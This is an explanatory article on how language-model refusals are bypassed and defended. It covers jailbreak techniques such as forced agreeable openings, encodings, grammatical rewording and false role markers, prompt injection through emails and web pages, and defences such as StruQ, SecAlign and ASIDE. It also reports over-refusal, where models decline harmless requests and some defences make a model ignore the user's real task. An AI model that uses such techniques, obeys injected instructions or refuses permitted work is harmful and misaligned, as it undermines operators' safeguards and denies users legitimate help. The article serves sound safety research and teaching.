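# Testing whether language models' refusals hold up against adversarial prompts from one version to the next

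## What is a refusal, and what counts as getting past one?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer. A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the user asked for, or at least the part that matters. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers it when it would otherwise refuse. Developers respond by changing the model or the software around it, and they release new versions every few months. Researchers can test whether a new version's refusals hold up better than the old one's, but they first have to decide what they are testing and what counts as a failure.

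Real test requests deal with weapons, malware or abuse, but a harmless example works the same way. Suppose a restaurant chain offers a cooking assistant and has trained the model behind it to refuse only requests for the chain's house sauce recipe. The assistant should still help with any other sauce and tell customers which allergens the house sauce contains.

### A conversation is one long text

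Before a language model responds, software joins the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The sequence usually opens with system text, in which the service's operator sets out how the assistant should behave, followed by the user's and assistant's messages in order. Markers show which role each piece belongs to, and a last marker shows that an assistant's reply starts now. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a model trained for chat still only continues a sequence. If the last marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

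The model therefore receives the chain's rule about the sauce in the same form as a customer's attempt to talk the assistant out of following it. Any extra weight the rule carries comes from training. Earlier replies matter too, because if the assistant has already given away half the recipe, that half is part of the text it is continuing.

### How a model learns to decline

Training on a huge body of text first produces a base model, which will continue almost any text it is given. If the sauce recipe was in the training text, a base model given the first few lines may well supply the rest. The developer then trains the base model further on example conversations, including some in which a customer asks for the recipe and the assistant politely says no.

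The next step is training on feedback. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chat model so that its replies get higher scores from the second model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes this procedure. In a variant, an AI model makes the comparisons using written principles.

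None of this deletes the recipe from the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes safety training as leaving a model's abilities in place and teaching the model to use them selectively, depending on how legitimate and harmless a request appears. But the user writes the request, and so supplies the evidence of its legitimacy. If a customer claims to be the chain's new head chef, the model has only the customer's word for it. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training text, since a recipe that the model never learned is much harder to get out of it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this filtering alongside later training as a safeguard inside the model.

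Training can also make a model refuse too readily. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, the cooking assistant might refuse to discuss any tomato sauce, or to tell a customer whether the house sauce contains nuts. A few added words can cause over-refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model without extra defences refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, but refused 39 when an added prompt primed it towards refusing. The added prompt blocks nothing by itself, so the whole increase came from the model declining requests it would otherwise have answered.

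### The safeguards around the model

A safeguard is any measure that keeps harmful output from the user, and trained refusal is one kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection after the conversation. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case allowed and disallowed. It could check input and stop a message about the house sauce before the main model processes it, or check output and cut off a reply when the quantities start to appear.

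Account monitoring works over a longer period. Fifty differently worded questions about the sauce from one customer in one evening would stand out, even if each looked innocent, and the provider could then restrict the account. OpenAI treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds access control in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), meaning rules about who may use a model at all. Such layering is usually called defence-in-depth, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes its purpose as limiting the damage when a single safeguard fails.

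The provider is responsible for some of these layers, and whoever builds on the model is responsible for others. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer, describes this division for each product. Anthropic runs its safety classifiers on its own servers. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supplies a framework for checking input and output, but the application's developer has to write the rules. If the restaurant chain had rented a model instead of training one, it would have got the provider's malware filters but would have had to build its own filter for the sauce.

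A model can be released with or without classifiers on top of its trained refusals. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request and Claude Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that their successors are the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable. A jailbreak that worked on Mythos 5.1 but failed on Fable 5.1 would have got past the trained refusal and then been stopped by a classifier.

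### What a tester can see

Someone who tests through a chat window is testing the provider's system text, the model, the filters and the account monitoring together. They see only the final text, so they often can't tell which layer produced a refusal. The system text is also a safeguard. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's replies in some conversations about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that parts of child safety could be improved. The company largely dealt with both by changing the system text of claude.ai, its chat site. A tester who reached the same model by another route, without that text, could still find the weaknesses.

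Testers can learn more through a developer interface, which lets programs send requests. The tester writes the system text, but the provider's filters and monitoring stay in place. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three outcomes. When a classifier intervenes, the response includes a label giving "refusal" as the reason it stopped. When the input fails a validation check, the program gets an error code. When the model itself declines, it refuses in ordinary text.

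Automated tests can go wrong here in two ways. First, the label comes with a response that technically succeeded and may contain no text, so a script that looks only for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss the refusal. Second, under an option called fallback, another model answers a request that the first model's classifier has declined. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later turns of the conversation can then go straight to that other model for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a tester who overlooks it will attribute one model's behaviour to another. Inspect, the testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports fallback but uses it only if the tester asks for it.

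A safeguard may also weaken a model's answer without the user knowing, which to a tester looks just like a poor answer. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the same system card described measures, invisible to the user, that made Claude less effective at helping to build competing frontier models. Anthropic's documentation now lists requests for such help among those that its classifiers openly refuse.

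A tester who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs them privately faces only the model's trained refusals. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. They expect "guardrailed" systems, which add filters and other controls, to resist better than bare models. Scores for a bare model are weak evidence of how well a commercial service that adds filters to the same model would resist.

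### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that obtains content the system would otherwise refuse to give. Using an elaborate story to get a mayonnaise recipe is not a jailbreak, because the assistant would have given the recipe to anyone who asked. A technique is a general way of building jailbreaks, such as putting the request into code, and one technique can yield thousands of different prompts.

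Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the hostile text comes from a third party rather than the user. An assistant that can read emails or web pages takes their contents into the same sequence of tokens as everything else. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sets out the intended order of authority: system text first, then the user, then the conversation history, and last whatever the assistant's tools bring in. Suppose a manager at the chain asks the assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains a line telling it to forward the sauce recipe to an outside address. If the assistant does so, it has treated data as an instruction. The attacker is the sender of the email, and the manager is the victim.

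Jailbreaks and prompt injections also need different tests. An injected instruction can be for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, which no refusal training would cover. A model could refuse every user who asks for confidential information and still leak it by email when it follows an injected instruction.

### Which replies count as failures

Some replies are hard to classify as either a refusal or an answer. The table shows four replies the cooking assistant might give when a customer asks for the house sauce. "Failure" means that the safeguards failed and the attacker succeeded.

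| Reply | What the customer gets | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't share that recipe, but I can suggest a similar sauce." | Nothing about the recipe: a full refusal | No |
| "It's made with tomatoes, vinegar and spices. I can't give the amounts or the method." | What the menu already reveals: a partial answer that withholds the part that matters | No |
| "I really shouldn't share this", followed by every quantity and step | The recipe, behind a refusal in name only | Yes |
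| "Of course! Pick good ingredients, balance sweet and sour, and simmer until it tastes right." | Nothing usable: a reply that sounds willing and is empty | No |

Partial answers are harder to classify. If the second reply had given exact amounts for everything except one spice, most cooks could work out the rest, so it would be hard to call the reply a refusal. Maple and colleagues score how far a reply would help someone carry out the harmful act. They give 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for specific information that someone could act on. The second reply in the table would get a 1, and the third would get a 2 regardless of its opening words. Maple and colleagues separately score whether the reply treats the act as acceptable, and in most of their categories the top score on either scale makes a reply a violation. A reply that encouraged an act of violence would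 therefore be a violation even if it gave no useful information. Nothing in the sauce example corresponds to treating a harmful act as acceptable, so only the first scale applies.

Refusals also vary in tone. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) separates hard refusals, which are flat denials, from soft ones, such as advice to consult a professional, but counts both as refusals. The study found them by searching replies for typical phrases. This method is reasonable for the study's 2,390 legitimate requests, which came from a student cyber defence competition. In a jailbreak test, though, the same kind of search could easily count the third reply in the table as a refusal.

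A classifier used as a filter can also stop a reply halfway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the part already received. A customer watching the screen may already have read that part, and if it contained the quantities, the safeguards failed.

Once a judge (a person, a word list, a classifier or another model) has decided which replies count, the arithmetic is simple. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of requests tested:

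attack success rate = requests for which the attack worked ÷ requests tested

Suppose a tester writes 50 different requests for the secret parts of the recipe, applies one technique to all of them, and finds that 12 replies give the secret away. The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 50, or 24%. If 5 of the same 50 requests succeed when the tester asks plainly, the technique has added only 7 successes. For this reason, Maple and colleagues consider the attack success rate alongside the rate for plain requests. The judge's rule matters just as much. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, so the empty fourth reply would raise their score.

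### Snapshots, updates and upgrades

To compare versions, a tester has to know which model produced each reply, and product names don't reliably identify it. To repeat a test, the tester needs a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent.

Other names are pointers that the provider can move to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released the name chat-latest on 28 May 2026 for the model then running in ChatGPT, and moved it to a newer snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A tester who sent the 50 sauce requests to chat-latest every week from June to the end of October would have tested four models under one name.

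Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, borrow two terms from software engineering to describe changes to a model. An upgrade is the release of a new version, and an update is a smaller change within a version. They note that OpenAI announces some updates by email and makes others without notice. Until 16 February 2024, the name GPT-3.5 referred to a snapshot from June 2023, and afterwards it referred to one from January 2024. Liu and colleagues had begun testing GPT-3.5 weekly in the fourth week of 2024, so the snapshot changed a few weeks into their series.

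The form of a model's name does not show whether it is a pointer or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for the lifetime of a fixed snapshot's name, but the safety classifiers and the software that routes requests can change around them. The company says such changes are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI made a similar change on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to run their evaluations again.

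## Why can rewording a request change the answer?

The same snapshot of the cooking assistant may refuse one request for the house sauce recipe and answer another worded differently. Since the model hasn't changed, the difference must come from how it responds to wording. Researchers have offered several explanations since 2023, which lead to different expectations about which weaknesses a new version will lose.

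### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. Suppose a customer asks the cooking assistant to open its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement and then give the house sauce recipe. Training discourages the model from ignoring harmless instructions, such as the request for a cheerful opening. Once the model has written that opening, a refusal would be an odd way to continue, so the objectives of continuing plausibly and following instructions both favour giving the recipe.

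Mismatched generalisation happens when a model's refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can understand. A model first learns from a vast range of text, then learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. The cooking assistant may have learned a simple code from web pages but seen refusal examples only in plain English. If a customer writes in that code, the model can read the request but has never learned to refuse it in that form.

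Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. For competing objectives, they changed one element of a prompt and kept the rest. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of the requests, and asking for a plain greeting worked on 6%. Telling it to avoid the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those instructions worked on none. The samples are small (22% against 6% is seven requests against two), but both differences are in the direction the explanation predicts.

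To test mismatched generalisation, the requests were put into a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read it and gave harmful answers to 34%.

Neither company had published its training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood".

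### Ordinary grammar can be enough

Stronger evidence for mismatched generalisation came from open models, whose training data researchers can inspect and change. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning, much as "Give me the sauce recipe" might become "How do you make the sauce?" They tried every form on 16 models, with ten attempts per request. The most effective form raised the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over plain commands, depending on the model. In three model families the rise was larger for the bigger model.

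A likely cause is that chat models are trained mostly on commands, which made up between 59% and 87% of the requests in three public training collections. To test this, Klerings and colleagues trained two new models from the same base. The refusal examples were all commands for one model and requests in varied grammar for the other. For the most effective grammatical form, the attack success rate was 85% for the command-only model and 8% for the other. But for plain commands, the rate was 0% for the command-only model and 23% for the other. The researchers suspect this is because the varied set contained fewer refused commands, while the rest of the training data still consisted largely of commands to obey.

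According to a theory in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), teaching a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them internally. This helps explain why a refusal learned for the house sauce will carry over to close paraphrases but may never reach a distant one. It may also carry over to a harmless question about tomato sauce, so the same process produces over-refusal. In that study's experiment, the chance of refusing ordinary requests rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. Stock phrases seem to add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in training replies from the explanation that follows, and finds that formulaic openings make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

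### Refusals that depend on their first words

Another explanation concerns the reply rather than the request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of that model had no refusal training, but when they supplied the opening words of a refusal for it to continue, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so training could make it look safe just by changing how its replies begin.

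They also compared the two versions' predictions word by word along harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The arithmetic behind it is a product of two probabilities:

chance of giving the recipe = chance of starting to give it × chance of continuing once started

Suppose refusal training cuts the chance that an assistant starts to give a harmful recipe to 1 in 1,000, but once it starts, it still has a 9 in 10 chance of finishing. It will then give the recipe less than once in 1,000 plain requests, but nine times in ten if a prompt makes it certain to start.

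Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In training on feedback, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

To test whether depth mattered, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. This training cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 42% to 3%. For attacks that use text optimised to produce an agreeable opening, the rate fell only from 37% to 18% on the same requests. Depth was evidently a large part of the problem for supplied openings and a smaller part for optimised prompts.

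Later work has confirmed the shortcut but found that training can also affect later parts of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies models that state a decision to refuse or comply before they reply. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made untrained models completely safe in its tests, much as Qi and colleagues would expect. Trained models forced to "comply" were still less harmful than untrained models, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. How far into the reply the effect extends also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

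A model's internal activity also seems to register harm well after the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal grows stronger as a harmful reply continues, but that it is clear only when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and shows poorly in the text of the reply itself. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the shallow view in selected models and settings but does not establish it for models in general. Depth also does not explain everything, since Klerings and colleagues found that deeper training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed did not eliminate the sensitivity to grammar.

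### A direction for refusal

For every token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers. A direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

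A successful rewording may work by weakening the model's internal refusal signal, which is a direction in its activations. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised string of text weakened this signal until a harmful request looked much like a harmless one. They warned against drawing broad conclusions from one string and one model. They also said that their main finding, that a single direction controls refusal, might not hold for larger or commercial models, and that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as danger.

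A later study by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals and replies that ask for missing information. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. When the safety direction was removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they should decline for reasons unrelated to safety. Refusal is harder to isolate in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them and found that removing one direction worked less reliably and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

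The most useful revision for understanding jailbreaks distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate internal signals for the two. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. Klerings and colleagues saw something similar. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every grammatical form, even where refusals fell sharply. However, its accuracy was only about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

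Refusal may also depend on only part of the moral information in a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in the open model OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the wider activity behind the model's moral judgements. If so, a story that weakened the harm signal could get an answer from a model that would still call the act wrong when asked. The causal test used 42 pairs of requests on that one model, and a less direct check on a Llama model suggested the opposite, that refusal draws on broad moral content.

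*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) suggests that a refusal concentrated in one place in the network is not easier to talk around. The paper compares three base models trained by three methods. Training on written reasoning about safety spread the refusal signal more gradually through the network than training on preferences between replies, which produced a sharper peak, at least in the Llama and Qwen models. But on 2,000 adversarial prompts, the preference-trained Llama failed 22% of the time and the reasoning-trained one 45%, and the order was the same in the other two models. How easily a user can get past a refusal with words therefore seems to be separate from how easily someone with the weights can switch it off.

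### Why one prompt often works on several models

A wording that gets one company's model to answer a request it should refuse may also work on another company's model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this with 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength by its average score for harmful, helpful replies, and judged its success by the best of the ten.

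Researchers measured how similar two models were using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better an adversarial prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. None of the highly similar pairs showed a weak relationship, though some dissimilar pairs showed a strong one. This relationship reflects whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, not how many work, so a well-defended model could share another's weak points and still fail far less often.

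Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to carry over. They trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests, which made the two more alike, and jailbreaks then carried over more often. They argue from this that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just inputs that safety training missed. But the two explanations can both be true. If a model extends refusal from one request to another according to how similarly it represents them, models with similar representations will tend to have gaps in the same places.

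A prompt that gets past one model's refusals often fails on another. In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built prompts on four models and tried them on three others. Average success ranged from 4% to 43%, depending on the technique. They attribute the highest rates to tendencies that language models share, such as continuing a reply in the way it began.

### Predicting which models are susceptible

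If similar models fail on similar prompts, a tester might estimate a new model's weakness from its resemblance to models already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this on 79 models without access to their internals. They sent every model the same few prompts, mapped the models so that those with similar replies were close together, and predicted each new model's attack success rate from its neighbours.

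The method was meant to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. That score came from combining the map with the attack success rate measured directly on the same 50 prompts, with 84% of the weight on the direct measurement. The map alone scored 0.87. The map helped most with five prompts or fewer, when direct measurement is too noisy to trust.

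Harmless prompts produced a map about as useful as a typical set of harmful ones. Susceptibility therefore goes along with some general habit of replying, though this result doesn't show which habit. The headline scores rely on a word-list judge, which counted willing but empty replies as successes. Helm and colleagues predicted the success rate of a fixed set of prompts, so they measured resistance to known attacks, which may differ from resistance to new ones.

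### What would count against each explanation

Only some of the explanations say what should happen as models improve.

| Explanation | What it predicts for better models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Prompts that set instructions against refusal keep working in new wordings | Models trained in the usual way follow instructions better, yet stop giving in to new prompts of this kind |
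| Mismatched generalisation | A technique starts working when models gain the ability it needs, and fades when refusal training covers it | The weakness remains after training has covered that kind of input |
| Shallow refusal | Techniques that control a reply's opening fade as training reaches further into the reply | Deeper training makes no difference to those techniques |
| Refusal direction | Nothing about improvement; a successful prompt should leave the refusal signal weak | Prompts succeed while the signal stays strong |
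| Shared representations | An old prompt works on a new version to the extent that the two represent text alike | Very similar models fail on different prompts |

Mismatched generalisation has passed the most demanding test, because when Klerings and colleagues changed the training examples, the weakness largely changed with them. Its prediction that more capable models can be more vulnerable is less well supported. Xu and colleagues found that a cipher-based technique succeeded on 10% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 43% to the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits the prediction. It succeeded on almost none to o1-mini, perhaps because training had covered the technique. But the success rate was highest, at 68%, for a small Mistral model, which ability alone would not explain.

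The competing objectives explanation is much harder to test. Nobody has an independent measure of how strongly a model leans towards following instructions or towards refusing, so after any failure one can say that the tendency to follow instructions was stronger. Wei and colleagues did predict that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. They also found that one technique can stop working while the model stays vulnerable to others. All the role-play prompts they tried failed on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, but at least one of their other techniques worked for each of the 32 requests.

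Old prompts may also stop working because a new version represents text differently from the one before and so has different weak points. The cooking assistant's new version could then refuse every wording that once revealed the sauce recipe and still be no harder to break. To find out, a tester would have to search for new wordings against the new version.

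## How do false markers and encoded text get past a refusal?

A user can change the form of a request without changing its aim. One technique exploits delimiter ambiguity by including text that resembles the markers between speakers in a conversation, so that the model misidentifies who is speaking. Another is encoding, which means writing the request in a cipher, a computer code or a language that is rare in the training data.

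### How a chat template marks who is speaking

An application normally passes a software library a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool (the role for text that the assistant's tools bring in). The library applies the chat template, a fixed pattern that puts markers around each message, and converts the result into a single sequence of tokens. Many templates use reserved tokens as markers. These are entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary typing should never produce.

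A customer might type the exact characters that spell a marker. A well-written library turns those characters into ordinary tokens for letters and punctuation. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences, assumes a library of this kind. If the library is carelessly written, it turns the characters into the real marker, and the customer can then end their own message early and start another that appears to come from the restaurant chain.

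Even with a careful library, text that merely resembles a real marker may mislead the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model starts from the same list of numbers for a token wherever it occurs. The word "sauce" therefore starts out identical in the chain's rule and in a customer's message, and the model has to work out from the surrounding text which one belongs to an instruction. A real marker is evidence of this, but the model may also treat a near copy of a marker, or a passage in the format of the assistant's own earlier replies, as evidence.

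If the model mistakes a customer's words for the chain's, it gives them the chain's authority, because developers deliberately train models to put system text first. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary training conversations reinforce this priority, since the replies in them almost always follow the system text.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this weakness to one in early payphones, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who could whistle the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, but a language model still receives everything through a single channel.

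### Style can outweigh the markers

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on the markers. They put copies of neutral web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Since every copy had the same words, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

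The researchers ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 83% with no markers. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, the probe again gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text. How the text sounded affected the probe's results far more than its markers did. In 200 real conversations tested on four models, text that sounded like a user still scored 76% to 88% as user text when its markers attributed it to a tool.

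This confusion also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages and asked an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) to summarise them. Over 1,000 attempts, they varied only the text around the command. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The surrounding text might have affected the score and obedience separately, but the relationship also held among passages that claimed the same role. In another test, on harmful requests, the researchers removed the style of a trusted role from an attacker's text but kept its argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

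The later a system instruction came in the sequence, the less strongly the probe registered it as system text, and extra system markers didn't help. A rule at the end of several pages of system text may therefore have less effect than the same rule at the top. The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may keep roles apart better.

### Filtering out false markers

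The simplest remedy is to stop users from typing real markers. StruQ, built by Chen and colleagues, replaces the markers with reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that spells one. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another.

StruQ tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 208 tasks that each had a harmless command hidden in the data. Without a defence, false markers identical to the real ones made the hidden command work 96% of the time on both models. Altered markers worked 61% to 93% of the time, so a filter that catches only exact copies would still let most attacks succeed. StruQ therefore also trains the model. Half of the training examples are ordinary. Most of the others have an extra instruction planted in the data, paired with a reply that answers only the real instruction. If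 a manager asked for a summary of an email that contained a request for the sauce recipe, the correct training reply would be only the summary.

With the filter and the training together, no attack that relied on false markers succeeded more than 2% of the time. Adding instructions to the prompt was much less effective. A warning placed before the data reduced the success rate on Llama from 96% to 83%, and repeating the original task after the data reduced it to 39%.

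StruQ was much weaker against text that a program had optimised using the model's internals. These attacks worked 58% of the time on Llama with StruQ, down from 97% without it, and 56% of the time on Mistral, down from 99%.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the remaining weakness to what the model learns from. StruQ's training makes the right reply more likely but never shows the model the wrong one. A classifier with few possible answers hardly needs to see it, since making one answer likelier makes the others less likely. A language model can produce so many replies that the right one and the wrong one can both become more likely. SecAlign uses pairs of replies and trains the model to widen the gap between them:

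gap = log(probability of the right reply) − log(probability of the wrong reply)

The method measures each probability relative to the one the model gave before training, which discourages unnecessary changes. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

A later test showed that this could make a model much less useful. Meta-SecAlign applied SecAlign to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that need tools, fell from 14.7% to zero. But the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack, which the attack success rate doesn't measure, also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Often that was the user's own request, and the model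 returned nothing.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. In otherwise identical training, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, with an attack success rate of 1.9%. It is unclear why the completion rate exceeded the undefended model's 59.8%. The method also worked on models from 4 billion to 109 billion parameters. Optimised attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model, down from 98.1% before training. They succeeded against SecAlign 53.8% of the time in the same test, compared with 8% in the earlier one. The models and set-ups differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the lower one evidently doesn't apply to every model.

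### Marking data inside the model

ASIDE builds the boundary between instructions and data into the model instead of leaving the model to learn it in training. It groups the numbers that represent each token into pairs and, if the token belongs to data, rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "sauce" in an email would then be represented by different numbers than the same word in the manager's instruction, and the model could distinguish the two from its first layer onward. The rotation adds no parameters, and a false marker cannot undo it, because the software decides which tokens to rotate.

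Zverev and colleagues trained several open models this way on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Compared with models that had only special markers and a prompt explaining them, average attack success rates on four tests of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1% and 45% to 36%. An earlier design, which adds a learned quantity to the numbers instead of rotating them, made almost no difference on the same tests. The gains from ASIDE are smaller than those from training against attacks, but they come from the architecture alone. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) extends the idea by also supplying the signal in the model's intermediate layers.

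All these methods need software that can separate instructions from data. An email program can do this because the manager's request and the email come from different places. In a chat window, the customer is a legitimate source of instructions and may also be the attacker. The StruQ and Meta-SecAlign papers both exclude jailbreaks for this reason, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a model will refuse a user's own request.

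### An order of authority

To resist jailbreaks, a model needs to treat the user's text as instructions with lower priority than the system's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this. They wanted the model to follow a lower-priority instruction when it fits with the higher-priority ones, such as a customer's request for an answer in Spanish. If the instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-priority one, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

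For examples without conflicting instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, spread the parts over different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicts, they trained the model to answer as though the lower-level instruction weren't there. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks.

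Over-refusal got worse on two sets of prompts that the researchers had designed to be confusing: harmless questions about the system text, and permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Similarly, the cooking assistant might refuse a customer a mayonnaise recipe because they asked for it through an elaborate story.

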